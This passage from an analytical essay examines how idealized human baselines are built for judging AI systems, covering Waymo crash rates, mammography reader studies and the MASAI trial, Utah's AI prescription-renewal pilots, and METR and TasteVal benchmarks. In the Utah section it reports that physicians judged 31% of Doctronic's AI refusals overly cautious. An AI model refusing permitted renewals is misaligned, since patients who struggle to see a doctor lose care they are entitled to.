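| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | Waymo | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | Waymo | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |

Waymo's newest peer-reviewed fleet study, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covers 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports the study's finding of 85% fewer serious injuries, which the UK government also cites. Waymo later reported 92% fewer serious-injury crashes over about 170 million miles. The higher figure doesn't show that the software improved. At the human benchmark rate Waymo currently uses, 56.7 million miles would produce about 12 such crashes, so one more or one fewer would have moved the first figure by about 8 percentage points.

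Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury figures, because fewer people are there to be hurt. Teoh and colleagues found nobody inside 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles. But Waymo reports a similar reduction in airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether anyone is in its car, so empty seats probably explain only a small part of the difference in injuries.

Some of Waymo's advantage may come from the car instead of the driver, but vehicle age seems to account for little of it. According to Waymo, a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles found that its fleet had 90% fewer injury claims than people driving models from 2018 to 2021, and 92% fewer than drivers in general. These figures imply that people in the newer cars had about 20% fewer injury claims than average.

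The San Francisco estimates show how much the human baseline depends on matching the location. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars had only 35% fewer reportable crashes than human drivers there, compared with 76% fewer in Phoenix. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo estimates a human rate of 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. The correction for under-reporting explains about 40% of this gap. Another likely reason is that their IIHS comparison covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars drove mainly in the dense city. The 35% figure is therefore probably too low, although it comes from researchers independent of Waymo.

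### Does the margin also beat sober drivers?

For every outcome in the table, even at the low end of each range, Waymo's rate is lower than that of Goodall's model driver, who crashes a third less often than average. If the model driver's rate is as low as 26% of the average, Waymo's rate of reportable crashes, at 32% of the human rate, would be higher than the model driver's, but Waymo's own figures for injuries and airbag deployments would still be lower. Both comparisons assume that a percentage derived from mostly minor crashes also holds for more serious ones.

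An analyst can check the result for serious injuries without Goodall's data. The miles removed can't be negative, so the remaining crash rate is at least (1 − *c*) times the average. At the unfavorable end of its range, Waymo's rate of serious-injury crashes is 15% of the average. Lapse-free drivers could have a lower rate only if more than 85% of the human drivers in such crashes had lapsed. This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer serious-injury crashes than sober drivers in these cities, and fairly good evidence that they have fewer than attentive ones.

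The evidence is weaker for particular places and kinds of crash. The IIHS estimate for San Francisco is based on 25 Waymo crashes and ranges from 4% to 58% fewer than average, so it can't show that Waymo crashes less often than the model driver there. In Austin, Waymo had two crashes, about as many as human drivers would have had. The IIHS study counted three crashes with cyclists, so Waymo's rate could be well below the human rate or more than three times as high as it. Waymo's larger data set is more reassuring about cyclists, with 9 injury crashes where humans would have had 65. But it also includes 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment where humans would have had 13, and that difference could be due to chance.

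Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage in enough detail for the public to make even these comparisons. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which lets it cover every company that reports crashes to the federal regulator. This can reveal an unusual share of one type, but a company with an ordinary mix could still have twice the crash rate of human drivers.

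The data are thinnest for deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars up to the end of 2024. In their data, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, average drivers would be expected to have 1.1 fatal crashes over the distance Waymo had covered, with a one-in-three chance of having none.

Average drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. It reports three crashes with serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, unless police reports it has not yet obtained reveal others. To show with 95% confidence that its fatal crash rate is below the average driver's, Waymo could have had at most one fatal crash. If sober, attentive drivers have a third fewer fatal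 crashes than average, they would have been in about four over the same distance, and Waymo would need to have had none to show that its rate is below theirs. If their rate is less than half the average, 271.3 million miles would be too few to show this even with no fatal crashes.

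## Constructing the reference clinician

In driving, researchers can idealize one person by modeling a driver who has no lapses. In medicine, they more often combine several clinicians, or give one clinician better conditions than a hospital does, such as a quiet room and no time limit. They usually measure this baseline in a reader study, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of cases and researchers compare their accuracy with an AI system's. Researchers can see directly whether a simulated car hit something, but to score a diagnosis they must first find out what was wrong with the patient.

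### Fixing the right answers

The reference standard is the procedure that determines the correct answer for each case. *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* (Molins, Macià and colleagues, 2008) used two procedures for 200 mammograms. Laboratory examination of tissue had confirmed cancer in 30 of the women. The other 170 counted as healthy because they had no breast cancer after two years of follow-up.

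Researchers then score readers on sensitivity, the share of diseased patients they identify, and specificity, the share of healthy patients they clear. Both scores depend on how thoroughly the researchers looked for disease that every reader missed. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, counted a cancer as missed only if other readers caught it at the same screening. If two readers overlooked a cancer that appeared at the next screening, the earlier mammogram could still count as normal. Suppose a reader finds 80 of 100 cancers, colleagues catch another 10, and nobody sees the last 10. The reader's true sensitivity is 80%, but under this rule it is measured as 80 of 90, or 89%.

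When no biopsy or follow-up can settle a diagnosis, researchers often ask a panel of experts to decide. The test then counts the panel's mistakes as correct answers. If the panel is wrong about 50 of 1,000 cases, a perfect system scores 95%, while one that agrees with the panel on every case scores 100%. Such a test can show that a system beats individual doctors, but never that it beats the panel. Researchers can reduce the problem by giving the panel information that the individual doctors don't have, such as later scans.

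### Choosing the readers and what they may use

Molins and colleagues recruited 28 radiologists, who found 84% of the cancers on average (their sensitivity), with individuals ranging from 63% to 97%. They correctly cleared 64% of the healthy women on average (their specificity), with a range from 34% to 85%. A system that finds 90% of cancers would find more than the average radiologist but fewer than the best one. A threshold of 97% sensitivity and 85% specificity combines the best score on each measure, but there may be no radiologist who meets both, because a radiologist can find nearly every cancer by flagging nearly every woman.

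The 21 radiologists who routinely read mammograms found about the same share of cancers as the seven who didn't, but they cleared 66% of healthy women, compared with 56% for the other group. Recruiting only specialists would therefore have set a stricter threshold for false alarms while barely changing the one for missed cancers.

Readers also need the information they would have at work. Radiologists normally compare a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones. According to *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection*, most studies have found that these earlier images reduce false alarms without changing how many cancers readers find. Withholding the images from a study's human readers therefore causes extra false alarms, which makes the readers easier for an AI system to beat.

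The mix of cases is artificial too. In the set that Molins and colleagues used, 15% of the women had cancer, compared with about 0.7% in ordinary screening. Researchers enrich their sets with cancers because 200 typical mammograms would contain only one or two. But Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019), in *Fatigue in radiology*, describe a well-established "prevalence effect", in which radiologists find a smaller share of abnormalities when abnormalities are rare. An enriched set can therefore make radiologists look more sensitive than they are in practice, which raises the threshold an AI system has to meet.

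### Setting the margin

Finally, the researchers choose a non-inferiority margin, which is how much worse than the human comparator a system may be and still pass. Suppose radiologists find 80% of cancers and the margin is 5 percentage points. The system passes if the researchers can show, with a stated level of confidence, that its detection rate is no more than 5 points below the radiologists' rate.

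A small margin requires a very large study. If the system and the radiologists are equally good and examine separate groups of women, each group must include about 490 women with cancer to give a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 5 percentage points for the difference between them. At 7 cancers per 1,000 women, that means about 70,000 women per group. Researchers need fewer cases if the system and the radiologists read the same cases, which is another reason to use a fixed test set.

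Statistics can't determine the right margin. Among 490 women with cancer, a system at the limit of a 5-point margin would miss about 25 more cancers than the radiologists. Someone has to decide whether faster results, lower costs or fewer false alarms are worth missing those cancers.

### Three readers and a vote

The simplest way to build a better clinician from ordinary ones is to let several of them vote. Suppose three readers examine each patient independently, and each detects 80% of disease cases and falsely flags 10% of healthy patients. These figures are realistic for a single reading. HealthDay's *Facility Characteristics Influence Mammography Accuracy* (2008) covers an American study of 484,463 mammograms that found a sensitivity of 79.6% and a specificity of 90.2%.

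If the panel reports disease whenever at least two readers do, its sensitivity is

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.

The first term covers cases where all three readers find the disease, and the second covers cases where exactly two do. Together they show that the panel finds 89.6% of disease. The same formula, with 0.1 in place of 0.8 and 0.9 in place of 0.2, gives a false-alarm rate of 2.8%. The panel misses about half as much disease as a single reader and raises fewer than a third as many false alarms, even though none of its members has become more skilled.

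This gain depends on the readers making different mistakes. But dense tissue hides some tumors from every reader, and some harmless lumps look like cancer to everyone. The table shows what happens if all three readers share a certain fraction of their errors and the rest are independent.

| Share of errors common to all readers | Disease the panel finds | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.6% | 2.8% |
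| Half | 86.9% | 5.8% |
| Three-quarters | 84.2% | 7.7% |
| All | 80% | 10% |

Researchers can't assume that the first row applies, so they should collect the readers' individual answers and calculate the panel's accuracy directly. Readers who trained together or discuss the case before voting probably share more of their errors.

A panel's performance also depends on its voting rule. If one reader's suspicion is enough, three independent readers find 99.2% of disease but raise false alarms for 27.1% of healthy patients. If all three must agree, they find only 51.2% of disease, with almost no false alarms. A report that a system "matched a panel of three experts" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the rule.

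A generous margin can erase the whole difference between the idealized panel and an ordinary reader. With a margin of 10 points below the panel's 89.6%, a system that finds 79.6% of disease could pass in a large enough study, even though one ordinary reader finds slightly more.

No clinic gives every patient three independent specialists with unlimited time. Breast screening comes closest. In the Australian program that Soh and colleagues studied, two readers judge each mammogram independently and a third judges some of them. If a third reader independently settles every disagreement, the results match those of a three-person vote. In the example, the first two readers disagree about 18% of healthy patients and 32% of diseased ones, so a program could get the panel's accuracy with about 2.2 readings per patient. In another program, described in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*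 (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009), two radiographers and then two radiologists read each of 106,093 mammograms. In most of medicine, though, one clinician makes the decision, so a panel is a much higher standard than the care patients receive.

### The laboratory effect

The same clinician may perform differently in a study than at work. In *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur et al., 2008), nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had already read in the clinic, mixed with others they had not. On average, they performed better in the clinic than in the laboratory, and they also differed less from one another in the clinic.

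A baseline set at the average reader's laboratory score may therefore be too low, and a system that only just beats it could be worse than the radiologists it replaces. But if laboratory conditions also exaggerate the differences between readers, the best score in a reader study may be further above the average than the best radiologist is in practice, so a baseline set at that score could be too high.

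Soh and colleagues found signs of the opposite effect, with radiologists doing better in the test than in the clinic. Ten expert readers each reread 200 mammograms that they had judged in the clinic during the previous five years. Their median scores were higher in the test, apparently because they found more cancers, although the difference in sensitivity was not statistically significant. The researchers note that in two earlier studies where clinical readings were more sensitive, the radiologists had computer assistance or extra images only in the clinic, which suggests that the laboratory effect comes partly from removing those aids.

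Soh and colleagues' choice of mammograms probably explains some of their result. They designed each set to contain ten cancers the reader had found in the clinic and ten the reader had missed, so the intended clinical sensitivity was only 50%. If some of those misses were bad luck, the reader would catch a few on a second look without being any better in a test than at work. When a separate group of five experts read one of these sets twice, their median sensitivity was 70% both times. The evidence that tests overstate radiologists' clinical performance is therefore weaker than the evidence that tests understate it, but both studies are small. Researchers can avoid much of the problem by giving readers their usual tools and checking their test scores against their clinical records.

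### What fatigue costs

Reader studies usually give clinicians as much time as they want and seldom test them at the end of a night shift. How much this affects the baseline depends on how much worse clinicians perform when they are tired.

Several experiments that Taylor-Phillips and Stinton review found a drop in accuracy. In one, 40 radiologists and trainees looked for fractures before and after a day's work. Their score fell from 0.885 to 0.852, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In another, the accuracy of 12 radiologists and trainees was 0.926 during the day but 0.806 after an overnight shift. Experience seems to protect some readers. When looking for small growths in the lungs, trainees got worse over the day, but senior radiologists didn't.

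The evidence from hospitals is less consistent. An analysis of 2.9 million examinations found more major discrepancies between readings when shifts were longer and workloads higher. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* cites research in which radiologists' errors peaked between 10 and 12 hours into a shift. However, a randomized trial with more than a million women found no sign that readers detected fewer cancers toward the end of a batch of about 35 mammograms. In half of the reader pairs, one reader went through each batch backward so that the two wouldn't be tired at the same point, but these pairs detected cancer at the same rate as pairs who read in the same order. Because a batch of 35 is short, the trial provides little evidence about fatigue at the end of a 12-hour shift.

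Two studies of ordinary hospital work found no significant increase in errors at night. *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* compared shifts using 1,006 X-rays. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* describes a hospital where doctors handled about 20 reports an hour at night and 26 by day, and had 24 hours of rest before each night shift. The paper suggests that the lighter workload and enforced rest may explain the result. If so, a hospital can meet part of the idealized standard through scheduling.

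Combining clinicians seems to raise the standard far more than resting them does. The three-person vote cuts missed disease by 48% if errors are independent. Removing evening and overnight work from the human record gives a rough estimate of the effect of rest. For MRI and scans of blood vessels, the pediatric review reports major discrepancies in 0.15% of daytime readings, 0.20% of evening readings and 0.23% of overnight readings. If half of the scans arrive by day and a quarter in each of the other shifts, the daytime rate is 18% below the average. For ordinary X-rays, ultrasound and CT, the rates are 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight, so the improvement is under 4%. Time of day is an imperfect measure of fatigue, since patients who need scans at night may also be sicker.

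### Doctors without references

Researchers can also make the human comparator weaker than an ordinary clinician. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested a Microsoft diagnostic system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case began with a few sentences about the patient. The doctor or system then asked questions and ordered tests, and a language model with access to the full case file supplied the results. If the file lacked a result, the model generated a plausible one. A second language model graded the final diagnosis against the published one, using rules written by physicians.

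The human comparators were 21 physicians from the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. The researchers told them not to use search engines, language models or any other online medical source. They worked on the 56 most recent cases, spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each, and got 19.9% right, while the best physician got 41%.

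| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 model alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Microsoft's system, economical setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Microsoft's system, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Microsoft's system used o3 to play a panel of five doctors, including one who argued against the leading diagnosis and one who objected to expensive tests. In the most accurate setting, several panels worked on each case and another panel chose the answer. The test therefore compared a simulated team of doctors with real doctors who had to work alone.

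Nori and colleagues acknowledge most of the problems with this comparison. A primary care doctor who suspected a rare cancer would refer the patient to a specialist, and any doctor could consult a colleague, a textbook or a search engine. The researchers banned searches because the physicians might have found the answers in the published cases online. That is a legitimate concern, but they could have supplied an offline medical library or recruited specialists for each case. None of the patients were healthy, so the study also couldn't measure how often the system would diagnose a disease that wasn't there.

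The gap is so wide that better conditions for the doctors might not have closed it. An earlier study with similar material, *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023), counted an answer as correct if the right disease was anywhere in a list of up to ten. Unassisted clinicians succeeded in 33.6% of cases and the language model in 59.1%. Both studies are good evidence that a language model beats an unaided generalist on hard published cases, but they provide much less evidence about how it compares with a hospital.

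A voting panel of the same physicians would not have been a fairer comparison. Voting helps only when each member is right more than half the time. If three doctors each have an independent 20% chance of the right diagnosis and two must agree on it, the panel is right 10.4% of the time. For cases this hard, an idealized baseline would need to include the right specialist, and taking the best of several answers would set a higher standard than a vote. Nori and colleagues ask whether developers should compare such systems with individual physicians or with whole hospital teams, but leave the question open.

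### Ordinary care as the comparator

A trial can avoid constructing a reference clinician by comparing an AI system with the care patients already get. The largest recent example is MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. Researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

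In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Radiologists in both groups worked in the normal screening program, with whatever fatigue and interruptions that involves, so the laboratory effect could not distort the comparison.

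The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening round or within two years of the last screening. The rates in the table come from HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), and the other figures come from Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
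|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, which corresponds to roughly 82 cancers with AI and 93 without it, among about 53,000 women in each group. The 95% range for the difference runs from about 35% fewer cancers to 18% more, so the trial showed that AI-supported screening was non-inferior on this outcome but not that it was better. The non-inferiority finding depends on a margin that allows an increase of about 18%, and the same data would have failed to meet a 10% margin.

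The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. The figures in the table imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, but AI support reduced interval cancers by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the roughly 1.4 additional cancers per 1,000 would therefore not have been discovered before the next screening. Finding them early may have saved lives, or some might never have caused harm. AusDoc also reports 27% fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types, which suggests that at least part of the benefit is real.

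The saving in labor is clearer. An interim analysis found that AI support cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). A health service short of radiologists could reasonably adopt the system based on non-inferiority alone.

MASAI can't justify removing the radiologist, because at least one radiologist read each mammogram. Its comparator was double reading, which is ordinary care in Sweden. Where a single radiologist normally reads each mammogram, double reading would be a higher standard than local practice, much as a panel is.

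### What the US regulator compares

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no single reference clinician that every system must match. Most devices reach the market when their makers show "substantial equivalence" to a device already on sale, so the comparator is often another machine. For software that marks suspicious areas on scans, the FDA has generally looked for studies that compare clinicians' performance in reading scans with and without the software. Makers of the first digital mammography systems had to show in clinical trials that their systems were at least equivalent to film, based mainly on how well radiologists could find and describe abnormalities in each kind of image.

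These designs have a clinician read the images on both sides of the comparison, so they can show whether a tool helps or hinders its user, but not whether it is safe without a clinician. Comparing each device with an earlier one can also lower the standard over time. If each device's sensitivity for cancer is allowed to be 2 percentage points below its predecessor's, the fifth successor could be 10 points below the original device even though all five passed.

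### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing AI systems that are meant to act without a clinician. The state can temporarily waive its rules for companies in a supervised pilot, and it has allowed the telehealth company Doctronic to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. A chatbot checks the patient's identity and existing prescription, asks about symptoms, side effects and other medicines, then either renews the prescription or refers the patient to a doctor. It can't prescribe a new drug or change a dose.

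The human standard in Doctronic's contract is vague. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires "clinical equivalency" with traditional care. Physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy, then every decision for the next 1,000 patients after the fact, then a monthly sample of 5 to 10%. The review plan lists agreement with physicians as a benchmark but doesn't specify how much agreement is enough.

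A second company, Legion, has numerical targets for its renewals of psychiatric drugs. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. The first target allows at most four disagreements, so a system that physicians would disagree with 3% of the time in the long run still has about a 13% chance of passing that stage.

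Agreement is a poor measure of safety when nearly every request is routine. If physicians would refuse 1 renewal in 200, a program that approved everything would agree with them 99.5% of the time and would pass both stages on average, while approving every dangerous renewal. A better test would include enough patients who should not get a renewal and report how many of them the system caught, just as an enriched set of mammograms includes enough cancers to test detection.

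Another difficulty is that the choice of reviewers and the way their judgments are combined can favor the AI. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. Agreement rose to 97% when approval by either physician counted. But this procedure could only raise the score, because the second physician didn't check the renewals the first had approved. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent evaluation.

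In the other 28% of cases, the AI declined to renew, and physicians considered 31% of those refusals overly cautious. Such caution is probably safe, but it makes the system less useful to patients who struggle to see a doctor.

According to a presentation by the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* project, reviewers agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. If that is right, two physicians agree on roughly 91% of these renewals, and a human doctor would almost certainly fail a test that required 98% agreement. Legion's narrower range of drugs may produce fewer disagreements. If it doesn't, Legion's target is an idealized standard that nobody seems to have chosen deliberately. The target might also reward a system for imitating its reviewers, including their mistakes.

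Utah's officials and doctors disagree about which human the AI should have to match. In a letter objecting to the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Medical Board (2026) described a conscientious physician: "Each refill requires reassessment and clinical decision-making." The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) instead describes how renewals often happen. A covering doctor works through a queue of requests with limited review, and pharmacists in most states can issue emergency refills from dispensing records alone. The office therefore argued that requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's full health record would hold it to a standard that several existing services don't meet.

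This is again the choice between the careful driver and the average one, and the office acknowledged the weakness of its own position in the memorandum. A pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them, but a chatbot can do neither. A full record also matters most in long-term illness, because a dose that was right last year may be wrong now that the patient's kidneys are weaker. The office recommended encouraging patients to share their records but not requiring it.

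It did set firm requirements for particular hazards. It proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. Patients on certain blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a physician after about 90 days. These rules don't depend on what an ordinary clinician does, and some are probably stricter than ordinary practice.

The FDA is supposed to regulate AI that directly affects medical decisions, and some experts think Doctronic's does, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic regards its system as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not say whether it had sought the FDA's permission. Because the FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026), Utah is in practice setting the human standard.

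Doctors were still reviewing every Doctronic refill in July 2026, although the company expected to fully automate the process soon. By October, Utah's pilots also included Nolla and August AI (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warns in commentary described by TechTarget that vendors may change a system substantially after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. After such a change, an agreement rate from the first 1,250 patients would describe a version of the software that is no longer in use.

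## Constructing the reference programmer

In coding, researchers usually construct an idealized human by choosing whom to recruit, how long each person may work and which attempts count. Each choice can make the reference programmer faster or more reliable than the people who attempted the tasks.

### METR's timed professionals

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times people on software tasks and uses the results to measure what AI agents can do. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, which ranged from picking the right file in a second or two to projects of up to 30 hours.

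For all but the shortest tasks, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They averaged about five years' experience, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. METR paid them for up to eight hours per task, with bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than the others.

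On most tasks, people worked toward a target score, and METR set the task's length at the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. (The geometric mean of three times is the cube root of their product.) On a few machine learning tasks, METR instead fixed the time at eight hours, told people to score as high as they could, and used their average score as the pass mark for AI. These people could use AI tools, so the pass mark may be higher than unaided people would have set.

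METR then fits a curve to each agent's results. For a task that takes people time *t*,

probability of success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ),

where *h* is the agent's time horizon and *β* determines how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. Demanding more reliability shortens the horizon considerably. Kwa and colleagues found that agents' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, so an agent with a two-hour horizon would complete 80% of tasks only if they took people about 20 to 30 minutes.

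The human times determine the whole scale. If METR doubled them all, every agent's horizon would double too, although the agents would be no better.

### Dropping the failures

METR kept 286 of roughly 460 attempts on its main group of tasks. It excluded most of the others because the person failed, and a few because of problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools.

An invented example shows what this does. Five programmers attempt a task with an eight-hour limit. Three finish, in 2, 3 and 4.5 hours. The other two run out of time, and would have needed 12 and 24 hours. The two ways of computing the task's length are

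successes only: (2 × 3 × 4.5)^(1/3) = 3 hours

everyone: (2 × 3 × 4.5 × 12 × 24)^(1/5) = 6 hours.

An agent that completes half of such tasks has a three-hour horizon by the first method and a six-hour horizon by the second. Dropping failures therefore makes AI look less capable. It also idealizes the human, because the three-hour programmer never fails and works at the pace of the people who succeeded, although two of the five real programmers failed.

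However, some failures have little to do with ability. Kwa and colleagues admit that their pay scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. If the two programmers in the example had quit after 20 minutes for that reason, they might have finished in three hours had they stayed, and leaving them out would be right. The researchers believe that a substantial fraction of the real failures had causes of this kind, which don't apply to AI. They also applied their own formula to the human attempts and got a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours, even though METR would have paid people for eight. They consider the 1.5-hour figure artificially low.

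*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, found that taking failed human attempts into account raised AI time horizons by 28 to 47% but changed their doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are thus a better guide to how fast AI is improving than to whether a particular system has reached a particular human level. A safety threshold depends on the latter.

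Motivation can matter even more. One way to define human level is as the task length at which an AI's success rate falls to that of the human participants. The LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* gets the figure in its title from this kind of calculation. But if well-motivated people could do about twice as well as METR's participants on the longest tasks, the same method would give Claude 4.5 Opus a horizon of 35.9 minutes. A measure that changes this much with one assumption about bonuses is unusable as a deployment threshold.

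### Contractors and maintainers

METR's contractors were skilled but new to each project. To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with a repository's maintainers on five real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. Maintainers then scored the work. A score of 0.75 or more meant the work could be merged into the project, and 0.25 meant it needed minor changes first.

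| Work | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a missing-file error | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1.0 |
| Change the weights in a statistical procedure | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 |
| Half of an issue that contained two jobs (contractor had a slightly different version) | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1.0 |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 |

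Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. The AI agents' success rates were roughly what the contractors' times would predict, and much lower than the maintainers' times would predict. For instance, adding the comments took a maintainer under five minutes, but three AI models from 2024 failed at it in about 30 attempts. The gap is too large to ignore, even with only four comparisons.

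METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. If the ratio from these issues held for longer work, a maintainer would need 27 to 96 minutes for a task that takes a contractor eight hours. The ratio is probably smaller for METR's main tasks, which METR designed to need little background knowledge. Still, a company can use METR's times more or less as they are to decide whether an AI agent can replace a freelancer, but it needs to time its own maintainers to decide whether the agent can replace them.

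### Longer tasks, fewer people

As AI agents improve, METR needs longer tasks to test them, and it is hard to find people who will spend days on each one. Time Horizon 1.1, the January 2026 version of the test, has 228 tasks (METR, 2026). Thirty-one of them should take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of those. For the other 26, researchers estimated how long the reference programmer would take.

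Such estimates are imprecise, and so are measured times. In a March analysis of its own data, METR (2026) calculated that 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. A single attempt at a four-hour task could easily be recorded as 80 minutes or 12 hours. Averaging reduces this error. At the noise level METR measured, the geometric mean of three successful attempts would fall within a factor of about 1.8 of the true length 80% of the time.

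These errors inflate the horizons of the best agents rather than canceling out, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times are too high. METR tried to correct for this and lowered the horizons by about 30%, but couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Dropping failures biases the horizons in the opposite direction, and nobody can say with confidence which bias is larger.

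Human time is also an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the 228 tasks with 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. An agent can therefore improve its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This may be partly because people are slow to get started. In recordings of tasks that took 5 to 15 minutes, METR's researchers saw people spend between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

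The newest version of the method dates from 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present results for public AI models on work relevant to AI research and warn that these abilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work that a computer can't score. In one task, AI models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. For work like this, the reference human is the person judging, and the judges' standards matter much more than a time limit.

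### The best of three experts

*TasteVal*, Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn's test of research judgment, sets a higher standard than METR's by counting only the best human attempt on each task. Its 24 experts were spread over eight tasks, with at least two on each. If each expert took one task, the baseline is typically the best of about three people rather than the best of 24.

The difference is large. If people's scores on a task follow a normal distribution, the expected best of *n* scores, measured in standard deviations above the mean, is

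*n* ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*x*,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(*x*) is the share of people who score below *x*. The table applies this to a task on which experts average 100 points with a standard deviation of 20.

| Experts who attempt the task | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 111 |
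| 3 | 0.85 | 117 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 131 |
| 24 | 1.95 | 139 |

The typical best of three experts scores 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, at about the 80th percentile of experts, and the typical best of 24 scores 1.95 above it, at about the 97th. A system that scores 125 beats the typical best of three but scores well below the typical best of 24.

The best of three is also an erratic standard. All three experts will be below average one time in eight, so in a test with eight tasks and three experts each, the "best expert" will probably be below average on at least one task. Some of a winner's margin is also luck. If luck accounts for half the variance in scores, the winner of three would average only 0.42 standard deviations above the mean on a second attempt.

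In *TasteVal*, an expert or an AI designs experiments, and a separate AI agent, the same in every attempt, writes and runs the code. Each attempt has a budget of 40 hours on one high-end processor and 120 hours overall. Jaffe and Sherburn then compare how much computing the expert and the AI needed to reach the same score. If an expert uses all 40 processor hours to reach a score that the AI reached after 20, the AI's "compute multiplier" is 2.

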